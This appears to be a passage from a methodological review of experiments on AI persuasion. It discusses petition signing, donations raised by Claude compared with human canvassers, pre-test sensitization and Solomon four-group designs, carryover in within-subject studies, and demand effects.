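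The effect on clicking is the least certain. It amounts to about 7p per person and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. The effect on donations was more robust to higher stakes. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the conversation added 12p to donations, about 4% of their average bonus, which is close to the share for everyone.

A conversation that only made people feel generous would give them no reason to choose the organisation over GiveWell, so the 11.3-point effect suggests some attachment to the cause or the organisation. Some of the effect could also come from a wish to be consistent, because people who have just signed an organisation's petition may feel awkward about taking its money away.

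Better persuasion strategies probably don't explain all of the larger effect on signing in the second experiment. The instruction to give information about the issue appeared in both experiments, and it raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. Unless that difference is due to chance, changes in the petitions, the models or the participants must explain part of the increase.

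### Do the conversations that change attitudes also gain signatures?

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes, so it matters whether the version of a conversation that most increases agreement also gets the most people to act. In the first petition experiment, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on action was near zero (0.05) across 15 versions (five models, each with three types of persuasive instruction). In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18 across eight strategies.

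These correlations are across versions of a conversation, not across people. Supporters of a petition may be far more likely than opponents to sign it in every version, and the correlation across versions could still be zero.

If each version counts as an independent observation, the rough 95% intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Both include a fairly strong positive relation. The first interval is probably too narrow, because each model appears in three of the versions.

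Random error also pulls such correlations towards zero. In the first experiment, each version had about 430 participants, so chance alone would typically move its signing rate by about two percentage points. In the second, there were about 1,000 per strategy, and the published test of whether the strategies differed allows a rough calculation. Its statistic was 22.4, and the average would be 7 if all eight strategies were equally good at gaining signatures. That suggests that about 1 − 7/22.4, or 69%, of the variance in the estimated signing effects was real. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the attitude effects was real too. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear, on average, as

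0.5 × √(0.69 × 0.90) ≈ 0.39

The shrinkage was probably greater in the first experiment, where the groups were smaller. Finding no significant correlation is therefore poor evidence that there is none.

#### Information and learning

Other results from the same experiments are better evidence that attitudes and signing respond to different things. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, participants' average rating of how much they had learned from the conversation correlated at 0.87 (rough interval 0.65 to 0.96) with the effect on support for the petition, but at −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) with the effect on signing. The two correlations differ clearly even with so few points, though the first may be somewhat inflated because the same people rated both their learning and their attitudes. The second experiment had nearly the same correlations, 0.85 and −0.16, but with only eight strategies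 their intervals overlap.

Instructions that raise support more do not necessarily raise signing more. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two raised signing by about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, the information strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, while the other seven strategies raised it by about 20 on average. With 1,000 people per strategy, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

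The most effective strategy for signing let the model combine all the others and raised the signing rate by 23.7 points. The next best were helping participants plan when, where and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments (20.6). Even the least effective strategy for signing was about two-thirds as effective as the best. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so the choice of strategy mattered much more for support than for signing.

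#### Supporters and everyone else

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. They describe these analyses as exploratory.

A hypothetical example shows how this could remove the correlation between the two effects. Suppose half the participants oppose a petition and half support it. One version of the conversation moves every opponent from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale. Average support rises by one point, but people at 4 rarely sign, so the number of signatures hardly changes. Another version changes nobody's opinion but persuades a fifth of the supporters to sign now rather than later. The first version has a larger effect on attitudes, while the second produces more signatures.

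A ceiling on the attitude scale could produce part of this pattern, but a robustness check by Hackenburg and colleagues indicates that ceilings don't explain the difference between attitudes and signing.

Signing also has a floor, which a check on the attitude scale alone would not address. Suppose the conversation adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds of signing. If it adds 1, an opponent's chance rises from 2% to 5%, while a supporter's rises from 40% to 64%, a gain of 3 percentage points compared with 24. Campaigners who want signatures would still get most of them from supporters. But the concentration among supporters is weaker evidence that opinions and actions have different psychological causes, because an equal increase in log-odds can produce it.

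### Donations to a human or an AI fundraiser

A conversation with a model can raise more than the few pence in the petition experiments when it is aimed at a donation from the start. In the last of their experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI on an unrelated topic. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, and didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

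| Comparison | Extra money given, in pence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against control | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| Claude against canvassers | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The difference of nearly 15p is well established, but the claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less so, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be as small as 1.5p or as large as 11.6p. The ratio could therefore be anything from about two to more than ten.

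Claude increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points compared with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors by 12.9p. The second figure is harder to interpret because it compares only people who chose to give. If Claude persuaded some reluctant people to donate a few pence, their gifts would lower the average among its donors while raising the total. The average over everyone, including those who gave nothing, avoids this problem.

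About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either kind of fundraiser, and the difference between the two was 1.4p (−2.2 to 5.0), with the whole interval well below the original 14.7p advantage. Participants may still have believed what they learned about the charity, since someone can think that donations work but feel that she has already given.

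The experiment also shows that measuring what people do can leave it unclear why they did it. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive methods the researchers asked about, including six that Claude's instructions had not singled out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A participant who has just given away 80p may well look back on the conversation more favourably.

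### A developer's tests of behaviour

AI companies have begun to include behaviour in their safety evaluations. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, while others read one-sided information cards instead. They then had two chances to act on their final opinion, one of which involved money. The organisations, investment funds and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only at the end.

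| Subject | Act without payment | AI compared with cards | Act with payment | AI compared with cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Agreeing to sign a petition anonymously | More often | Giving part of a bonus to a campaign group | No detectable difference |
| Investment | Asking to consult a financial adviser | No detectable difference | Investing an extra bonus | More often |
| Health | Asking to consult a health adviser | No detectable difference | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement | No detectable difference |

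The AI had more effect on investments than on requests for financial advice, the opposite of what we would expect if it produced only acts that require little commitment. This is probably because the model argued for one of two funds, so investing followed directly from the conversation. Someone the model has fully convinced may see no need for an adviser, so successful persuasion could make the request less likely.

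The petition measure has a different problem, because it combines a change of opinion with a change in willingness to sign. The software offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers measured how often people signed one on the AI's side. Suppose Ruth moves from 35 to 55 while talking to a model that favours the 20-mile limit. She now sees a petition for the limit, whereas at 35 she would have seen one against it. If she signs every petition she is offered, her signature now counts for the AI's side, even though the conversation made her no more willing to sign. The result therefore isn't independent evidence that the opinion was sincere.

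Differences between countries are another reason not to treat actions as a more exact measure of belief than ratings. Participants in India were more likely than those elsewhere to make a commitment and to spend money in the policy and health tasks, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their existing beliefs less often. People may differ in how readily they agree to a request, whatever they believe.

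### When an act is good evidence of a belief

An act is the strongest evidence of a belief when it makes sense only if the belief is true. A participant who stakes her bonus on an investment fund loses money if she is wrong about the fund, and she has few other reasons to choose it. This resembles payment under a scoring rule, except that the participant chooses an action instead of reporting a number.

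Signing a petition is a less direct measure of belief. Ruth's signature depends on whether she thinks a lower limit would prevent injuries, how much she minds slow journeys, whether she expects petitions to work and how she feels about campaign emails. An AI could completely change her mind about injuries without getting her to sign, or get her to sign by changing only how she feels about campaign emails. For a factual claim, such as whether injuries fell in other towns, a truth rating measures belief more directly than a signature does, though it is easier to fake.

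If the question is whether AI could affect politics, the signature may be the better measure, regardless of what Ruth believes. A campaign benefits as much from an existing supporter who finally acts as from a convert. An experiment that measured only attitudes would miss the effect on that supporter and underestimate what the AI can do.

Politeness is hardest to rule out when an act takes little money or effort and immediately follows the conversation. The separate website and the request for an email address make it unlikely that politeness explains most of the 12.8-point and 19.7-point effects, but participants may still feel they ought to do what their partner has just asked. Researchers could offer the petition a few days later, without mentioning the conversation. They could also randomise how much money or effort the act takes, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the bonus, because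 an effect that disappears when the act takes slightly more probably never reflected a strong commitment.

The order of the questions matters too. In the petition experiments, participants rated their support for the petition after the conversation and then decided whether to sign. Somebody who has just reported strong support may sign to be consistent with that answer. Asking half the participants to decide before rating their support would show how many signatures depend on the rating.

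## Whether answering the first question changes the effect of the conversation

Rating the 20-mile limit before the conversation might itself change Ruth's opinion of it. If the pre-test shifts everyone's answers equally, the treatment effect stays the same, because the control group took the pre-test too. Pre-test sensitization occurs when taking the pre-test changes how far the conversation moves people, which statisticians call an interaction between the pre-test and the treatment. The invented averages below show both cases.

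| | Post-test, control conversation | Post-test, persuasive conversation | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-test | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| Pre-test that raises every answer by 3 | 51 | 61 | 10 |
| Pre-test that also makes people harder to persuade | 51 | 59 | 8 |

The three-point rise in the second row would matter only in an experiment without a control group, where it could be mistaken for persuasion. In the third row, sensitization is −2 points.

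The 8 points in the third row are still a correct estimate of how the conversation affects people who have just rated the speed limit. Researchers make an error when they apply that figure to people who talk to a chatbot at home, because those people haven't answered a questionnaire first.

### Why a first answer might matter

Researchers who avoid pre-tests mostly worry that participants will try to be consistent. Ruth answered 35 before the conversation, and she may stay near 35 afterwards to avoid looking fickle. Repeating the question would then produce smaller effects, a prediction that McDonald and Hanmer (2023) call the "opinion anchor" hypothesis in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*.

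Commitment also predicts a smaller effect, but it doesn't depend on an audience. Once Ruth has put a number on her view, she may start to treat it as a position to defend, even if she knows that nobody will read her second answer. The AI then changes her mind less, whereas with consistency it does change her mind but the post-test doesn't record it.

Answering the first question could increase the effect of persuasion by drawing attention to the topic. A participant who has just answered a question about foreign aid may notice a sentence about foreign aid that she would otherwise have skimmed. This seems less important for AI conversations, because a participant who spends nine minutes discussing speed limits will notice the topic anyway.

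Thinking about her first answer could make Ruth easier or harder to persuade. She may realize how little she knows about accidents, which would leave her more open to the model's evidence, or she may recall her best objections before the conversation starts. Guessing the purpose of the study could also have either effect, since someone who expects to be asked again may change her answer to please the researchers or resist changing it.

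A pre-test can also shrink an effect by acting on the control group. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, raise this concern about questions on race. If the questions bring racial attitudes to mind for everybody, including the control group, a treatment that works the same way adds less. The same could happen in Ruth's experiment if much of the conversation's effect came simply from getting people to think about road safety.

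These influences can cancel out. An experiment that finds no sensitization on average may include some people who stuck to their first answer and others who paid more attention because they had been asked the question.

### Solomon's four groups

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that measures sensitization directly. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups: treatment with a pre-test, control with a pre-test, treatment without one and control without one. If T and C are the average post-tests of the treatment and control groups, and the subscript shows whether they took a pre-test (1) or not (0), then

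sensitization = (T₁ − C₁) − (T₀ − C₀)

The first bracket is the treatment effect among people who took the pre-test, and the second is the effect among those who didn't. The figures in the first and third rows of the table give a sensitization of (59 − 51) − (58 − 48) = −2 points. The effect of the pre-test on people nobody tried to persuade is C₁ − C₀, or 3 points.

The design needs many participants because the formula combines four averages, each with its own random error. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 and there are n people in each group, each average has a variance of 625/n, and the sensitization estimate has a variance of 2,500/n. Its standard error is therefore 50/√n. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, so detecting two points of sensitization takes about 4,900 people per group, or nearly 20,000 in total. Detecting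 an ordinary treatment effect of two points without a pre-test would take about 4,900 in total.

Adjusting for the pre-test helps only in the two groups that have one. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment reduces the required sample to about 3,300 people per group, which is still more than 13,000 in total.

A finding of "no significant interaction" in a small study is very weak evidence against sensitization. With 50 people in each group, an experiment could reliably detect sensitization only if it was around 20 points or more, which is larger than most of the persuasion effects in this literature.

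### What the comparisons found

The psychologist Robert Lana tested this idea on attitudes in the late 1950s and found little sign that a pre-test made people more responsive to persuasion. In 1982 Victor Willson and Richard Putnam combined 32 studies from education and psychology and found that people who took a pre-test scored, on average, about 0.22 standard deviations higher on the post-test. That is mainly evidence of the plain effect in the second row of the opening table. People do better on a test of knowledge or skill when they have practised it, whether or not the lesson in between worked.

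The six studies by Clifford and colleagues (2021), which found little difference between the designs, resemble AI persuasion experiments more closely because they measured political attitudes in modern online surveys. Their paper quickly changed how political scientists design experiments. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler counted at least 88 studies that had cited it by January 2025 to justify measuring outcomes twice.

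Jordan and colleagues thought six experiments, all on students or online volunteers, were a weak basis for such a shift. In the summer of 2024, they ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults from AmeriSpeak, whose members a research organisation recruits at random, and from the opt-in suppliers Prolific and Lucid. Every participant completed six short experiments in one survey. For each person, software randomly assigned two of the experiments to have only a post-test and the other four to have a repeated measurement.

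In three of the six experiments, participants rated a policy, saw either a treatment or a comparison text, and rated the policy again. People with and without a pre-test were both randomly assigned to one of the two texts, so each of these experiments is a Solomon design. The next table shows the effect without a pre-test and then with one, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
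|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that foreign aid is about 1% of the federal budget | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 6.8 | 6.3 → 5.6 |
| Saying which party favours importing prescription drugs | 12.5 → 5.5 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 11.0 → 7.7 |
| Describing a benefit, not a risk, of genetically modified organisms | 16.2 → 12.9 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 14.4 → 12.4 |

(The figures for prescription drugs show how much the treatment widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans.)

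The effect was smaller with a pre-test in all nine comparisons. Only three of the differences were statistically significant on their own, which is unsurprising because the Solomon design needs many participants to detect such differences. But if a pre-test made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all nine results would fall in the same direction only about 1 time in 256. Jordan and colleagues estimate the average reduction in these experiments at 21%.

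The other three experiments tested question wording, for example whether people support spending more when the question says "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". In the repeated design, participants answered both versions. The reduction averaged 15%, but it was less consistent and not statistically significant (p = 0.153), largely because one experiment among Prolific participants found a large increase instead. Across all 18 comparisons, the average reduction was 20.0% (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

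That average may exaggerate the reduction. The analysis expresses each reduction as a share of the effect without a pre-test and scales the standard error in the same way. This gives more weight to comparisons in which the effect without a pre-test was large, and some of those effects were probably large by chance. The weighting doesn't seem to have mattered much, though, because a cruder calculation that avoids it gives a similar result. The 18 effects measured with a pre-test add up to a total that is also about 20% smaller than the total for the 18 measured without one.

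The results conflict with the 2021 paper less than it may appear. Jordan and colleagues collected nearly ten times as many observations, and a 20% reduction is easy to miss in a smaller study. The 2021 version of the foreign aid experiment had also shown a smaller effect with a pre-test. The published version of the larger study, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (2026), reports "consistent attenuation". It still recommends repeated measurement, but for "many" practical applications rather than the "most" in the earlier draft's title.

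#### Do people remember their first answer?

If the wish to be consistent explains the smaller effects, participants must remember roughly what they answered before. In one of their 2021 experiments, Clifford and colleagues asked participants whether their opinion had changed since the first question. Many whose answers had changed said their opinion hadn't. The researchers took this as a sign that people can't recall their first answer well enough to stick to it.

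Jordan and colleagues asked the same kind of question in the three experiments with texts. About 70% of participants gave the same answer twice. Among those whose answer had changed, 39% reported the change correctly, 50% said they hadn't changed, and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. This suggests poor memory, although people who want to look consistent would also say they hadn't changed.

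The researchers then divided participants by whether their report was accurate. Among accurate participants, the effect was 54% smaller than in the post-only design. Among inaccurate participants, it was only 2% smaller, which is indistinguishable from no reduction. People who remember their first answer may resist persuasion to match it, but these results don't establish that.

The treatment affects who counts as accurate, which weakens the comparison. Suppose a text about foreign aid moves someone up by one step without her noticing. She says she hasn't changed, so she is dropped from the accurate group and her change isn't counted there. Someone who ignored the text and says she hasn't changed stays in the group. The accurate group will therefore show a smaller effect even if memory plays no part. Jordan and colleagues point out this problem and note that 33.9% of treated answers were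 inaccurate, compared with 29.3% of control answers.

The figures also suggest that something like this happened. About 68% of participants were accurate, so a weighted average of the reductions in the two groups would be roughly 37%, well above the 21% for all participants together. Differences in how the analyses weight the experiments may explain part of the gap. Still, splitting participants into these two groups can't show how much of the reduction comes from consistency.

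#### Does it help to separate the two questions?

Researchers often put the pre-test at the start of a survey and the post-test at the end, so that participants have time to forget. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the amount of material between the two, from nothing to about 20 short items. Separation didn't reduce the problem. Each extra item reduced the effect by around 1.4% of the average effect.

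It would be odd if forgetting made people more consistent, and the researchers offer another explanation. Between the pre-test and post-test, participants also took part in other experiments that asked questions twice, so those with long gaps had more experience of repeated questions by the time they reached the post-test. The safest reading is that separating the two tests by a few minutes makes little difference in a survey of five to ten minutes. The experiment didn't test longer gaps, such as a day or a week.

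### Carryover when people receive both treatments

Some studies measure each person twice because each person receives both treatments. Suppose everyone talks with a model that supports the 20-mile limit and with another that opposes it, in random order, and rates the limit after each conversation. The true difference between the two models' effects is 10 points, but three points of the first model's influence persist into the second rating. That rating is therefore three points too high for people who start with the supportive model and three points too low for people who start with the opposing one.

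Comparing first ratings gives the correct answer of 10 points. Comparing second ratings gives only 4, because each group still carries some of the opposite influence. Averaging the two gives 7. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, a working paper from Peking University, derive the general result. If τ is the true effect and δ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders, the combined estimate converges on

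τ + δ/2

In the example, δ is −3 − 3 = −6, so the estimate is 10 − 3 = 7. Recruiting more people doesn't correct this, because a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 7. Carryover doesn't bias the estimate if it is the same in both orders. For example, if every first conversation raised the second rating by three points, δ would be zero.

An experiment with a pre-test and one conversation per person doesn't have this problem, because everyone has the same experience before the first rating. Of the 33 published studies that Liu and Zhang reviewed, 14 had this kind of shared first stage. Liu and Zhang say the concern about unequal carryover doesn't apply to these studies, and suggest that a shared first measurement may have the same average effect in every group.

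Comparing the treatment and control groups cancels out the effect of the pre-test only if that effect is the same in both groups. Suppose the pre-test changes the post-test by an average of s₁ points in the treatment group and s₀ in the control group. If τ is the effect of the conversation without a pre-test, the difference between the groups is τ + (s₁ − s₀). Random assignment doesn't guarantee that s₁ − s₀, which a Solomon design measures, is zero. The pre-test may affect someone who then hears a good argument differently from someone who then discusses an unrelated topic, such as cats.

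#### A test that can't grant permission

Liu and Zhang's advice about testing for carryover also applies to sensitization. The test is usually weak, but many researchers use the combined estimate whenever the test finds no significant carryover. In the 2021 welfare-wording experiment, which had 453 usable participants and a three-point scale, the smallest treatment effect that researchers could reliably detect from first ratings was 0.20 points, and the smallest carryover gap they could reliably detect was 0.34 points.

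Choosing the estimate based on the test result also makes the reported confidence interval misleading. Using figures based on the same experiment, Liu and Zhang calculate that a supposed 95% interval would contain the true effect 92.4% of the time if there were no carryover gap. With a gap of 0.19 points, it would contain the true effect only 43.3% of the time, because the test would often miss a gap large enough to bias the result.

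With a small Solomon design, it would be better to choose the main estimate in advance and use the interval around the sensitization estimate to report how large sensitization could be. A researcher who finds no significant sensitization may also be tempted to merge the groups and treat the matter as closed. For carryover, Liu and Zhang similarly recommend reporting how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

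Sensitization would have to be very large to overturn the best-known findings that AI can persuade people. If the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had no effect on people who took no pre-test, then the pre-test must have created the entire measured effect of nearly 12 points. Survey evidence suggests that pre-tests make effects smaller, so only the size of the effect is in question.

### Bias against precision

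Jordan and colleagues argue for routine pre-tests because researchers seldom need the exact size of an effect and mostly want to learn whether a treatment works and in which direction. In their experiments, repeated measurement roughly halved the standard error at the same sample size, which helps answer that question much more than a 20% reduction in the effect hurts. They think researchers who leave out a pre-test should now have to justify the choice. Clifford and colleagues had already encouraged researchers to adopt repeated measurement.

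Sceptics reply that random assignment makes the post-only estimate unbiased however people react to being asked twice. A larger sample can make an estimate more precise, but it can't remove sensitization. Jordan and colleagues accept two exceptions on these grounds. One is a large experiment on a strong effect whose exact size matters. The other is a very sensitive topic, where asking twice may increase the pressure to give a respectable answer, distress participants or make them leave the study.

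Post-only results are unbiased only if readers see all of them, which is a good argument for pre-tests. Jordan and colleagues simulated a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations in a sample of about 400. The post-only design detected it 52% of the time, and the design with a pre-test detected it 89% of the time, even though the pre-test reduced the effect. If journals published only significant results, the average published effect would be about 0.28 from post-only studies (39% too high) and about 0.17 from studies with a pre-test (15% too low).

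#### A worked example

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It includes both kinds of mistake because it equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. Suppose the true effect of a conversation on people without a pre-test is 10 points, the standard deviation is 25, and the two ratings correlate at 0.8. The table compares the designs for a pre-test that shrinks the effect by half a point and for one that shrinks it by two points, or 20%, the average reduction in the survey experiments.

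| Design | 500 people per group | 5,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-test | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Pre-test that shrinks the effect by 0.5 | 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| Pre-test that shrinks the effect by 2 | 0.90 + 4.00 = 4.90 | 0.09 + 4.00 = 4.09 |

If the shrinkage is half a point, the pre-test is clearly better with 500 people per group and slightly worse with 5,000. If it is two points, the pre-test is worse at both sizes. The two designs perform equally well when the number of people per group is 800 divided by the square of the shrinkage in points, which is 3,200 for half a point and 200 for two points.

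This is less favourable to pre-tests than the general advice from the survey experiments, because that advice is based on the assumption that effects are small. A true effect of 0.20 standard deviations would be five points on this scale. AI conversations often move people by ten points or more, so a bias of 20% would be large in absolute terms. A researcher who wants to measure the size of such an effect, and can recruit a thousand people per group, might well get a more accurate estimate without a pre-test.

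The conclusion reverses for experiments that compare models or prompts, nearly all of which are better off with a pre-test. If one model is truly one point more persuasive than another, and a pre-test shrinks both effects by 20%, the difference between them shrinks by only 0.2 points. The pre-test is then worth including unless each group has more than 20,000 people. It also leaves the order of the models unchanged if it shrinks all their effects in the same proportion. The proportions might differ if, for instance, one model discusses people's earlier answers at length and another ignores them.

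A pre-test still makes it easier to detect whether a conversation has any effect. If pre-test and post-test answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the pre-test reduces the standard error by 40%. The pre-test then helps unless it shrinks the effect by more than 40%, a reduction well above the survey average. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is only about 8%, so a weakly related pre-test could easily make the effect harder to detect.

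### From short texts to conversations

All the modern comparisons above used brief treatments, such as a sentence about the federal budget or a different wording of the question. Several features of AI experiments could make sensitization stronger or weaker than in those comparisons.

The conversation lasts longer than many of those surveys. Nine minutes of argument give Ruth a good reason to change her answer, and she may feel no need to excuse the change. But she also spends the whole conversation thinking about the opinion she has just recorded, whereas unrelated questions would distract her from the topic.

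Before the conversation, participants in AI experiments often write out their reasons as well as moving a slider. Defending an opinion in writing seems likely to commit people to it more than choosing a number does. The belief-first condition in *Just the Facts* changed the order of these steps but kept the pre-test, so it couldn't measure sensitization.

The model may also be given the first answer, as it was in the conspiracy experiments. If the model reminds Owen that he was 80% sure, he could feel bound by that figure. The model could also use the figure to fit its argument to his confidence, for example by asking what accounts for the other 20%. The pre-test is then both a measurement and part of the treatment, so removing it would change the conversation as well as the questionnaire.

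Personalization had a tiny benefit in the *Levers* experiments, where the model's information about each participant included their first rating. This suggests indirectly that passing the answer to the model has little effect overall, though useful tailoring and a stronger wish to be consistent might have partly cancelled each other out. The comparison doesn't measure sensitization, because everyone took a pre-test.

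AI can persuade people who have not answered the question first. The quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues had no pre-test, yet Claude led many participants to wrong answers. Persuasion in these studies therefore does not depend on a pre-test, but the quiz does not show whether a pre-test would have made it weaker.

If the 20% reduction carried over, published effects would be too low. The 13.2-point effect in the second experiment of *Just the Facts* would correspond to 16.5 points among people without a pre-test, or about 15 to 18 given the uncertainty in the average. The estimate is still too uncertain to use for correcting published results, because the reduction varied widely even among nine similar survey comparisons, from 10% to 56%. But the average reduction is a reason to doubt the common assumption that a pre-test must inflate the AI's measured effect.

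#### A test for conspiracy conversations

A Solomon design for debunking needs care because researchers also use the pre-test to determine who is eligible. They could ask everyone to name a theory and give their evidence, and have the model write the usual summary. A random half would then rate the summary before the conversation, and all participants would rate it afterwards. Within each half, software would assign some people to a control conversation.

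In this version, the model shouldn't see the rating, since it would otherwise have more information about one half of the participants than the other. The researchers could add another group in which the model does see the rating, to find out how seeing it changes the effect of the conversation.

Researchers can't apply the cut-off at 50 to people who haven't given a first rating. If they applied it only to the half who had, they would be comparing believers with a mixture of believers and doubters, and the treatment effect would differ for that reason alone. They would have to estimate sensitization from everyone in both halves, but could still report the effect on believers separately.

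### Remedies and what they cost

Moving the pre-test to an earlier session, perhaps a week before the conversation, makes participants more likely to forget their answers and makes the purpose of the study less obvious. This seems the most promising way to reduce participants' tendency to stay consistent with their first answer while still measuring it, though the survey experiments didn't test it. The drawbacks are that the two ratings would be less correlated and some participants wouldn't come back. If the correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.6, an experiment would need 78% more participants for the same precision. An earlier session would also solve the eligibility problem, because researchers could invite only believers to the conversation without a second pre-test.

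Filler questions are cheaper, but there is little evidence that they work. Jordan and colleagues still recommend including some unrelated material where there is room, because of the tentative link between remembering an answer and resisting persuasion. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), a preprint based on five surveys with 15,159 people, reports the finding in its title, so a few minutes of filler before the experiment probably won't affect the answers much. In an AI study, filler should probably go between the pre-test and the conversation, where it can distract Ruth from her number before the argument starts.

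Researchers can also ask different questions before and after the conversation. Ruth might first say whether a lower limit would have good consequences, and later say whether she supports it. She can't repeat her earlier number because the question is new, but she can still feel committed to her side of the argument. The two answers will also be less correlated than answers to the same question. Diaz and Rossiter found a correlation of 0.28 for a related question. At that level, adjusting for the first answer reduces the variance by only about 8%, which is hardly worth the effort of asking.

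Of these methods, only leaving out the pre-test for a random subset of participants measures sensitization, though it doesn't prevent it. Suppose an experiment has 2,000 people per group with a pre-test and another 500 per group without one. With the standard deviation and correlation used above, the estimate of sensitization would have a standard error of about 1.65 points. Its confidence interval would extend about 3.2 points on either side, so the researchers could rule out a large distortion but would probably fail to detect a two-point reduction in the conversation's effect.

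The subset is far more useful if many research teams include one. Twenty experiments of this size would together narrow the interval for the average to about 0.7 points on either side, which is enough to distinguish a 20% reduction in a ten-point effect from no reduction. Each team would need to use the same post-test wording in both parts of its experiment and publish the result whether or not it was significant.

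## Whether the second answer reports a changed belief

Owen rated "NASA staged the moon landings" at 80 before his conversation and at 60 after it. He may have become less sure that the landings were fake. He may also be just as sure as before and have lowered his rating because the model seemed to have put effort into its replies, or because he thought the researchers wanted a lower number. A change made for either of those reasons is a demand effect, and the slider records it the same way as a real change of mind.

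### The case for suspicion

A sceptic could argue like this:

1. By the end of the conversation, participants can tell what the study is about and which answer the AI is arguing for.
2. Some of them want to please the researchers or be polite to the AI.
3. A control conversation about cats doesn't put the same pressure on anybody.
4. So part of the difference between the groups may be compliance, not belief.

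The conclusion follows, but it only says "may". What matters is the size of the last two terms here:

measured effect = change in belief + compliance in the treatment group − compliance in the control group

Participants can clearly tell that the AI is arguing for them to change their belief. The instructions in *Just the Facts* described the purpose vaguely, as seeing how humans and AI engage with complicated topics. But the model then argued against the participant's theory for three rounds, and the participant answered the original question again. Owen can't tell from the screen what the researchers want, though, and they might be hoping he won't change his mind.

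The 2026 experiments in which models argued for conspiracy theories help to distinguish a wish to please the researchers from politeness to the AI. Most people would probably guess that university researchers don't want them to believe in conspiracies, so anyone trying to please the researchers should resist a model that promotes one. In the first of these experiments, Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two changes differed in size by 1.5 points (−1.0 to 4.0), which is well within chance. This is evidence against a general wish to please the researchers, but politeness to the AI could still explain the result, because a polite person goes along with whichever side the AI takes.

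Other results make it unlikely that politeness to the AI is the main cause. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by a comparable amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert. People are presumably at least as polite to a person as to a program, so politeness should have made that fall larger. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that participants couldn't reply to had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect (58% to 101%).

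People might move a slider five or ten points out of politeness, but they seem unlikely to move it 40 for that reason. In the same 2026 experiment, 16% of people in the debunking conversation moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, which contributed at least 6.4 points to the average change of 12.1. Only 7% moved that far when the model promoted the theory, so more of that effect comes from smaller changes, for which politeness is harder to rule out.

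If a control group's ratings barely fall, that doesn't show that people are unwilling to comply, because the control participants had nothing to comply with.

### Measuring demand by creating it

Researchers can't observe compliance directly, but they can add some on purpose and see how far the answers move.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total, and told a random part of the sample what the researchers expected to find. Telling participants the hypothesis didn't increase the treatment effects, as it should have if people like to confirm hypotheses. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects.

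Costello and colleagues rely partly on evidence of this general kind when they argue that demand effects are not a meaningful problem in online experiments. That evidence may not fully apply to AI conversations. In a typical survey experiment, each person reads one version of a text and answers once, so even someone eager to help has to guess how readers of the other version answered. Ruth's task is easier because she has already given a number and heard the model argue for one side for nine minutes, so she only has to move the slider toward that side.

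In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth pushed some participants towards higher answers and others towards lower ones. They used the two groups' averages as limits on the average answer people would give without any pressure. These limits should hold as long as the natural pressure in the experiment is no stronger than the deliberate push and people don't respond to a push by doing the opposite.

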